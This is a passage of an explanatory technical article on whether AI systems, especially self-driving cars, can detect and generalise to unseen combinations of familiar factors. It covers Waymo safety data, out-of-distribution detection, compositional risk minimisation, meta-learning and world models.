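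The difference varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* puts Waymo's crash rate below that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The comparison also depends on judgement, because companies must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers would not. IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a person to have reported them.

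Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. The IIHS study found a reduction of 81%, which makes the company's figure more credible.

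The evidence on deaths is still thin. Even 271 million miles without a death would only show that the rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, and that limit is slightly above the human rate of about 1. There has been at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another car. If that is the only death and it is counted regardless of fault, the limit rises to about 1.75. Waymo also updated its software during those miles, so they were not all driven by the same system.

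Waymo has good evidence, based on nearly 200 injury crashes, that its cars are safer than the average human driver on the roads where they operate. But injury crash rates are averages, so they are little help in judging how the cars handle a single rare situation, and they leave out failures that injure nobody. The cars that blocked intersections in San Francisco, for example, would be included only if someone had hit them.

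## Can a model tell that a combination is new?

A self-driving car that recognised an unfamiliar situation could slow down or ask for human help before it made a mistake. Researchers call recognising unfamiliar inputs *OOD detection*, where "OOD" broadly means any changed distribution. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Detectors are usually judged by their *AUROC*, the probability that a random new input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

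### Four ways to score an input

The simplest detectors use a classifier's confidence. For example, an input passes if the network gives its best label a probability of 0.97, but is flagged as new if the best label gets only 0.40. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this measures doubt about which known label fits rather than novelty. A familiar kind of photograph can cause doubt because it contains two known objects, while the network may confidently label an unknown object that closely resembles one known class. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar photographs pass. On average, confidence-based scores also let more than 60% of the new ones pass.

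A second kind of detector measures distance in the network's internal representation. If *h* is the vector in the last hidden layer, the *Mahalanobis* score is

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where μ_c is the average vector for class *c*, and Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training vectors vary a lot. The weakness is that a network only has to learn features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, because nothing in training had required the network to tell dogs from cats.

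Density-based detectors estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, but even a perfect estimate may not give the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and new ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of familiar values is the same at −2 and 2, so a detector that uses it gives both the same score, although a value of −2 is almost certainly familiar. This detector has an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging high values gives 0.92. But a developer who has only familiar data doesn't know on which side the new values will lie.

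The fourth method trains several networks from different starting weights and measures their disagreement:

$$\text{disagreement}=H(\text{average prediction})-\text{average of }H(\text{each prediction})$$

Here *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If one network gives "brake" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks give it 50%, the disagreement is zero.

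But networks trained in the same way can share an implicit bias. In the majority-vote example, random-features models learn the same low-degree function, so an ensemble of them would agree on the wrong winner. Weather ensembles have a related problem when their forecasts are too close together. Li and colleagues found that adding more familiar data can even make detection worse in an approximate Bayesian model, because the plausible sets of weights become more alike.

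### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Most of these tests used new objects, but in a new combination every element looks familiar. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) describes images of bottles of cherry, orange and banana juice, each labelled with a picture of its fruit. A detector that learns the colours and the pictures separately will accept banana juice with a cherry on the label.

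A detector could instead apply the idea behind set difference coverage to single cases and flag every combination missing from the training data. However, it would then flag many harmless combinations. Tonnaer's example is short people with big feet, who may be missing from a dataset of human bodies without being abnormal.

The earlier ten-factor example shows how many false alarms this could cause. After 10,000 recorded cases, about 60 of the 1,000 scenes that a car passes each day contain an unrecorded triple of rare values. Suppose the car handles 95% of these correctly, so 57 are harmless and three lead to a mistake. The table compares three detectors. The last one flags 90% of new scenes and passes 95% of familiar ones, which would be a good result on most benchmarks.

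| Detector | Harmful new scenes flagged (of 3) | Harmless new scenes flagged (of 57) | Familiar scenes flagged (of 940) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each value separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags every unrecorded triple | 3 | 57 | 0 |
| Good but imperfect novelty score | 2.7 | 51.3 | 47 |

With the last detector, fewer than 3% of the alarms are for harmful new scenes. Describing each scene in more detail would make this worse, because more scenes would count as new. For example, every weather forecast starts from a new state of the atmosphere, so a detector that flagged every new state would raise an alarm each time.

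One way to reduce false alarms is to compare how often two values occur together with how often they would do so by chance. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detection, uses such a measure to rate how well objects fit their surroundings:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}{-\ln P(a,b)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 1 if two values always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 if they never occur together. In the ten-factor example, a particular pair of rare values should appear about six times in 10,000 records, so its absence suggests that something keeps the two apart. A particular triple should appear only 0.16 times, so its absence is unsurprising. Co-occurrence counts can therefore identify suspicious pairs, but they cannot separate the three harmful triples from the 57 harmless ones.

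### When is detection possible?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect new cases from familiar ones alone. Suppose that a share α of the cases it meets in use come from an unknown new distribution. Leaving aside mistakes about the labels of familiar cases, the detector's error is

$$R_\alpha=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}+\alpha R_{\text{out}}$$

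where *R*_in is the share of familiar cases it flags and *R*_out the share of new cases it passes. Detection is *learnable* for a class of problems if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error on all of them as its training data grow.

A model generally cannot tell reliably that a combination is new if the familiar and new distributions overlap. Suppose that rainy nights make up 10% of familiar cases and 50% of new ones, that a detector can separate all other cases perfectly, and that a fraction α of all cases are new. Passing rainy nights as familiar then gives an error rate of 0.5α, while flagging them as new gives 0.1(1 − α), so flagging is better only if α is above one-sixth. The algorithm has no information about α or the new cases, so it cannot make the right choice for every value of α.

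Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that if the new cases can lie anywhere outside the support, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only when the number of possible inputs is finite. When it is finite, a large enough network can learn to detect them.

The ten-factor system has finitely many states, so it meets this condition. But an algorithm can satisfy the theorem by memorising every recorded state and flagging the rest. Its false-alarm rate is then the missing mass, which was 7.9% after 10,000 records. Each state's contribution to the expected missing mass, *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, is at most about 1/(*en*). To guarantee an expected rate of 1% for any distribution over the 9,765,625 states, the detector needs about

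$$n=\frac{9{,}765{,}625}{0.01\,e}\approx 359\text{ million}$$

records. Even then, it will flag every state outside the support, including the harmless ones.

Detection is easier if new cases lie at least some minimum distance from familiar ones. According to Fang and colleagues, a detector based on the nearest training examples then works, provided that the space of inputs is closed and bounded and the familiar classes are learnable. Handwritten digits and photographs fit this distance condition better than two similar road scenes do. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a 2024 extension by Fang, Li and colleagues, covers detectors judged by how well they rank inputs. The share α no longer matters under this measure, but similar impossibility results hold.

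Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition so that the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. They disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that separate supports are still not enough. They also proved that detection is possible under their definition if, besides the supports being separate, any one of these conditions holds:

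- There is a minimum distance between the supports.
- The familiar or the new distribution has a sufficiently smooth density.
- The familiar distribution has a density and a convex support.

Missing combinations often violate the last condition. Suppose fog density and pedestrian count are each scaled from 0 to 1, and training covers everything except cases where both exceed 0.5. The points (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) are in the support, but their average, (0.7, 0.7), is in the missing corner.

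### Benchmarks for wrong combinations

Standard benchmarks use new classes of object or entirely different datasets, according to the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025). An important exception is MVTec LOCO, a set of factory inspection images whose "logical anomalies" include missing, extra and wrongly combined parts. *LogicQA* (2025) reports 1,772 normal training images, 575 normal test images and 561 test images with logical anomalies, across five products.

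Recent detectors find these anomalies almost perfectly under controlled conditions. Efe and Temizel randomly darkened some test images, zoomed out on others and left the rest unchanged. These changes don't affect whether the parts belong together. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Original images | Mixed with darker and zoomed-out images |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 |
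| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 |
| New classifier, full training | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| New classifier, trained without darkening or zooming out | 93.2 | 92.5 |

CSAD and SALAD both depend partly on an image's distance from normal images, so a harmless change in lighting can look like a defect. The new classifier learned from both correct and incorrect combinations. A person described each correct product, a language model proposed ways to violate the description, and an image editor produced examples of these violations. The classifier's robustness came from this additional human knowledge about the product, which may not be available on the road. The changes in lighting and zoom were artificial, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real ones.

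Another approach is to check several rules about the parts separately. *EviRef* (2026) does this using about 20 normal images per task, and reports the best average AUROC of the compared methods under every lighting and camera condition in the VID-AD benchmark.

These benchmarks hardly test harmless new combinations, because in a factory any product that violates the specification is defective. Two datasets cover more varied scenes. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) provides 1,026 real images of familiar objects and actions, 479 of them in unsuitable contexts. It trains detectors on both suitable and unsuitable pairings, because normal examples alone do not show which pairings are incompatible. *Stranger Things* (2026) keeps an object, such as a zebra, and varies the objects around it, from ones that typically appear with it to ones that never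 do.

### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

A model can also become more confident as it becomes more wrong. *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies this in the Cognitive Gridworld, a task in which an observer infers hidden variables from a series of random signals. The probability of each signal depends on the variables jointly. An optimal observer tracks all their combinations, while a "naive" one updates its belief about each variable separately.

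Suppose that a road is either icy or dry and a camera lens either clean or dirty, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The camera registers a glint in each frame with these probabilities:

| | Clean lens | Dirty lens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dry road | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On an icy road with a dirty lens, about 30 of 100 frames will contain a glint. The naive observer uses only the average rates, which are 40% for a dry road and 60% for an icy one. Because 30% is closer to 40%, it concludes that the road is dry, with odds of about 11 million to one if the frames are independent. The optimal observer considers the dirty lens and gives ice a probability of 81%. More frames will make both observers more confident, but the naive one will still be wrong.

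Schwarcz measures the cost of ignoring interactions by the *factorization regret*, where *B*(*r*) is the final belief in value *r* of the variable of interest:

$$\text{FR}=\sum_r B_{\text{optimal}}(r)\,\ln\frac{B_{\text{optimal}}(r)}{B_{\text{naive}}(r)}$$

The factorization regret is zero when the two observers agree and about 12.7 in the road example. In the experiments, the naive observer's belief in the correct answer usually rose over time, but in a significant share of runs it fell below chance. This happened more often when the regret was higher. Echo state networks, whose internal connections stay random while only the output is trained, failed in the same way. Fully trained recurrent networks matched the optimal observer.

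Both types of network received the true interactions as input, so they differed in how well they could use them. The tasks were small, all relevant variables were known in advance, and no transformers were tested. The experiments still show that a confidence score can miss an interaction because the evidence that misleads the model also raises its confidence.

### Detecting novelty or detecting error

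The inputs that differ from a model's training data may overlap little with the inputs it is likely to get wrong, so a detector of novelty can be a poor detector of error. In the experiment by Cody and colleagues, when digits were rotated by 15 degrees, an alarm for unrecorded pairs of values would have caught about 31 errors, missed roughly 390 errors on the other images and raised about 130 false alarms.

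Experiments with robots give a similar result. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used five novelty scores to predict when a robot would fail at a task. In one comparison, the scores' *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures and the share of successes identified correctly, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5.

Training a model to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a set of outside images. The classifier became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes. A car trained this way might detect more unfamiliar scenes but drive less well in the harmless ones.

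A safe system mainly needs to predict errors and their consequences, and known failures can help with this. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a vision-language model given a list of failure types found in earlier data became better at separating unsafe driving scenes from merely rare ones. But an error detector is also a trained model, so it too needs an assumption about how factors interact in combinations missing from its data. A new combination is therefore still a useful warning that the error estimate may be unreliable.

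Acting on such a warning is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of a mistake, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the loss caused by a response that prevents it. In the ten-factor example, 5% of the new scenes led to a mistake, so slowing down for all of them is worthwhile if a mistake causes more than 20 times as much loss as slowing down. Stopping for confirmation at a dark traffic light may be worthwhile for one car but not when many cars do it during a power cut like San Francisco's.

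## Do models built from reusable parts generalise further?

A model can learn from less data if it learns a separate *mechanism* for each part of a system and a rule for combining them, because each mechanism needs data only on its own inputs. Suppose that in the system of ten factors with five values each, the next value of every factor depends on just two current factors. Each of the ten mechanisms then has 25 possible inputs, so there are at most 250 inputs to learn instead of 9,765,625 states. A state can be missing from the training data even when the data include the input to every mechanism.

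The saving occurs only if the system has such parts and the model learns them during training. Some researchers build the parts into a model's design, while others train an ordinary network on so many small tasks that it learns to recombine their elements.

### Scoring an unseen combination

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) developed a classifier for combinations of attributes missing from its training data. Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pictured on water or land backgrounds. The training data contain three of the four groups but no waterbirds on land. An ordinary classifier trained to predict the group will give the missing one a probability of zero.

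Compositional risk minimisation (CRM) gives each attribute, here the bird and the background, an *energy* function. The energy is low when a picture fits a value of the attribute well. The method assumes that energies add up, so that the probability of picture *x* in group *z* is

$$p(x \mid z)=\frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i)\Bigr)$$

where *Z*(*z*) is a constant that makes the probabilities total 1. Each energy function can use the whole picture, but none depends on two attributes at once. The model can therefore learn the energy for "waterbird" from pictures on water and the energy for "land" from pictures of landbirds.

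In the first step, a network learns the energies by classifying the training pictures into their groups. The score of a group is

$$-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i)+\ln p(z)-B(z)$$

where *p*(*z*) is the group's share of the training data and *B*(*z*) is a learned constant that stands for ln *Z*(*z*). The missing group has no pictures from which to learn its constant, and adding the constants of its parts would be wrong because *Z* depends on the whole combination.

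The second step calculates that constant from the training pictures of the other groups:

$$B^*(z)=\ln\,\operatorname*{average}_{x}\left[\frac{\exp\bigl(-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i)\bigr)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the model's estimate of how common picture *x* is in the training data. Dividing by *q*(*x*) corrects for the pictures coming from the wrong groups, as the weights did in the simulated crash tests, and the average is *Z*(*z*). The classifier then replaces the training shares *p*(*z*) with equal shares for all four groups.

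In a simpler example from Mahajan and colleagues, each case is a pair of numbers from one of four groups, which are normally distributed around (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The last group is missing from training. Apart from a shared constant, a group's energy is half the squared distance from its centre, so at the point (−1, −1) the four energies are 4, 2, 2 and 0. At that point, an ordinary classifier assigns a probability of 47% to each of the two neighbouring groups, while CRM assigns the missing group a probability of 1/(1 + 2e^(−2) + e^(−4)), or 78%.

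The guarantee covers any group that can be written as a weighted sum of training groups, with weights that add up to 1 and can be negative. For instance, a waterbird on land is a waterbird on water, minus a landbird on water, plus a landbird on land. With two attributes, this condition is the same as the connected-graph condition for additive tables. Mahajan and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible for groups that don't meet it.

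For *m* attributes with *d* values each, 2*c*(*md* + *d* ln *d*) randomly chosen groups are enough to cover all *d*^*m* groups with probability above 1 − 1/*c*, if *d* is large. With ten attributes of 100 values each, about 58,000 of the 100^10 groups are enough for 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that the true energies add and that the classifier is perfect on the training groups.

To test the method, the researchers removed one group at a time from the training data of five benchmarks. The training data of a sixth, NICO++, already lacked some groups. The table shows each method's accuracy on its worst test group, averaged over the choice of missing group.

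| Benchmark | Ordinary training (%) | Best of three rival methods (%) | CRM without the second-step constant (%) | CRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 75.5 | 55.7 | 78.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 60.5 | 68.2 | 58.7 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9 | 65.7 | 52.4 | 67.9 |
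| NICO++ (photographs) | 35.3 | 36.7 | 31.0 | 40.3 |

CRM did best on every benchmark, although its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the standard error. The calculated constant accounts for much of the gain. With five attributes of the faces instead of two, CRM's lead over the next-best method grew from 14 to 28.9 percentage points. But CRM still fell to 31.0% on MultiNLI with the least favourable choice of missing group, so additive energies are only an approximation for real data. CRM also had a slightly lower average accuracy than the best competing method on four of the six benchmarks.

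### Finding the right parts

CRM receives a label for every attribute, so the parts are specified in advance. A *modular network*, which divides its weights among separate modules, often has to learn what the parts are.

Models built from reusable parts can need far fewer training examples. Sampling ten points along each of nine inputs takes a billion examples. If the output is a sum of four terms, and each term depends on one number calculated from the inputs, ten points per term take only 40 examples. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar result for a simplified model of network training. In that model, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the number a suitably structured modular network needs stays the same.

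The exponential growth follows partly from an assumption, taken from earlier work, about how quickly the number of possible target functions grows with the number of inputs. Ordinary networks trained on sums of sine waves broadly followed the predicted trends, but made larger errors than predicted when data were scarce.

In the sine-wave task, each wave depends on a different weighted sum of the inputs. A module that starts with the wrong weights receives a mixture of several waves, which is hard to learn from. Boopathy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which modular networks trained unstably or ended up using only a few of their modules. They conclude that a modular design is often not enough, and propose a separate training rule that aligns the modules with the parts of the task. With this rule, modular networks generalised better on sine waves and on an image task, inside and outside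 the training distribution.

A high score on new combinations does not prove that a network has found reusable parts. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, trained networks to move or rotate a coloured shape. Shape, colour and action each had two values, giving eight combinations. The training set contained one combination and the three that differ from it in a single factor. These four are enough to determine an additive function. Three standard networks and one designed to represent each object separately all failed on the other four combinations.

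The researchers then built a network with a bias that suited one of their two tasks. It was nearly perfect on that task's unseen combinations, but its last layer, which they had designed to be readable, contained no reusable representation of shapes and actions. By choosing this design, the researchers had in effect solved part of the problem themselves, and the network was worse at tasks that the bias did not suit.

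### Practising on many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer and changed its training. They were responding to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", but that nothing in the design of a neural network requires the two abilities to occur together.

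Lake and Baroni's method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, trains a network on 100,000 small invented languages. Some words stand for coloured discs, and others change the discs around them. If "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" means three red discs and "kiki" means a blue disc, then "kiki blicket" must mean three blue discs. The meanings change from one language to the next, so the network can't memorise them and has to use the examples in its input. They reported that the network interpreted new phrases in new languages about as systematically as people do.

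The method moves the problem of missing data from phrases to languages. A phrase may be new within its language, but the language comes from the same distribution as the training languages. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) examined what happens outside that distribution. Every training language had four words for discs and three that changed the discs, and no change could produce more than eight discs. A rule could therefore be "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times."

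Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network did poorly on rules only slightly outside the training range and was inconsistent on many problems inside it. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment had managed without any special training. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why related abilities occur together, and that good performance alone does not provide one.

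The method works beyond language. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied it to puzzles about objects on a grid in *Compositional-ARC*. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip and objects near a grey one grow. The network sees examples of each change alone and of each pair of changes, and must then apply all three to a green L near a grey object. A network with only 5.7 million parameters solved 86.7% of such puzzles on average, although its training had never included the same three changes together.

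Accuracy fell to 21.0% without the examples of pairs, but was still 75.3% without the examples of single changes. So the network was much better at adding a third change to a familiar pair than at combining three separate changes.

Three general language models of the time, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved fewer than 3% of the puzzles, but they had no training in this format. A model specialised in grid puzzles improved from 0.7% to 78.2% when the researchers trained it briefly on the examples in the test puzzles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) suggests that such training mainly brings out what a model has already learned. In his experiment, a system that wrote programs, guided by the results of running them, was better at composing new solutions.

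### Objects that touch

A *world model* predicts how a situation will change after a given action, which lets a robot compare plans before it moves. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models still work when the goal changes. In one training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and in the new task it has to avoid the block. Every position and action is familiar, but many combinations of them are rare in the training recordings because the expert in them nearly always heads for the block.

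A model can fit such recordings by predicting what the expert usually does next and ignoring the action in its input. When the researchers changed only the action, the models' predictions changed less where the expert's behaviour was most uniform.

Some failures came from vision, since a new arrangement of familiar objects can produce an unfamiliar image. To separate this problem from the physics, the researchers gave other models the exact positions instead of images. These models planned at least as well as on the original tasks when the new goals only required moving through free space. They planned worse when the new goals involved pushing or handling objects, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

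A block on a line shows why contact matters so much. The block starts at position 5, and an agent to its left moves right by 1 or 4 units, pushing the block if the agent reaches it.

| Agent starts at | Agent moves by | Agent ends at | Block ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

If the last row is missing from the data, addition correctly predicts that the agent ends at 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, but wrongly predicts that the block ends at 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. The agent's start and its move have independent effects on its own position, so a model can learn each effect separately and recombine them. The start and move affect the block only in combination, and none of the first three rows shows that effect.

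A model can still generalise to some cases that involve contact. The block's final position is the larger of 5 and the agent's final position, and a model that has learned this rule can predict pushes from new starting points. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model can recombine mechanisms it has learned correctly if the few values that each mechanism depends on have occurred together in training within one kind of interaction, such as free movement, contact or grasping. This is much the same condition as in Kong and colleagues' theorem. Nam and colleagues propose the idea for future work and have not yet built a model on it.

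### When the number of objects changes

The number of cars, pedestrians and traffic signals on a street changes from scene to scene, so a fixed list of factors does not suit it. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, describe such scenes with one mechanism for each type of object. For example, a single braking rule applies to every car and takes as input all the signals that control the car and the pedestrians in its path.

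Even with a shared rule, the data doesn't determine what happens in unseen scenes. Suppose that, when no pedestrian is crossing, cars brake if *any* of their signals tells pedestrians to walk, but drivers do the opposite 20% of the time. Another possible rule, with the same 20% exception, is that cars brake if an *odd number* of their signals tell pedestrians to walk. The two rules make identical predictions for cars with at most one signal, so if the data contains only such cars, both rules fit it equally well. If a car has two signals and both tell pedestrians to walk, it brakes with probability 80% under the first rule and 20% under the second.

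Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that, without further assumptions, such an alternative exists for every model of this kind and every new arrangement of objects. They then show how assumptions about which objects affect which others can make some predictions possible. Neural networks built on these assumptions, which someone still has to supply, did better in simulated traffic than networks that ignored the relations between objects.

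### A limit for every agent

Some AI agents learn to act without an explicit world model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned one. Developers of such agents therefore can't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model by leaving it out of the design. The theorem covers environments with finitely many, fully visible states, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between them never change.

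A goal in the theorem can consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. Suppose that an agent reaches every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices alone then determine an estimate *P̂* of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

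The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a button opens a door with probability *P*, and the agent must choose between making the door open at most *k* times in *n* presses and making it open more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome, so the value of *k* at which its choice changes reveals *P*.

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when *P* is 50%. When *P* is 0.1%, the error can be almost 0.5 points, nearly five times *P* itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and still know very little about rare events. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action do not need a world model.

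Richens and colleagues tested agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions, and recovered fairly accurate models of it even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The models became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer sequences of sub-goals. Their theorem does not imply that an agent uses its model to plan, and it does not cover environments that an agent can only partly observe, such as a real road.

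The theorem, combined with the problem of missing data, limits how far any agent can generalise. Suppose the training data never include pressing the button in the rain. In one possible world, pressing it in the rain opens the door 90% of the time, and in another, 10%. An agent trained on these data will behave the same way in both worlds, so its behaviour gives a single estimate of *P*. To meet the standard in both worlds, with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, that estimate would have to be within 4.5 percentage points of both 90% and 10%. This is impossible, so the agent must fall short in at least one of them.

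A modular design does not remove this limit. It can build in the assumption that rain does not affect the door, and the agent will do well if that is true. Otherwise the agent has to press the button in the rain and learn from the result. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning of this kind wherever the world is too complex to model in advance, and they expect this learning to be limited by how fast agents can try things out.
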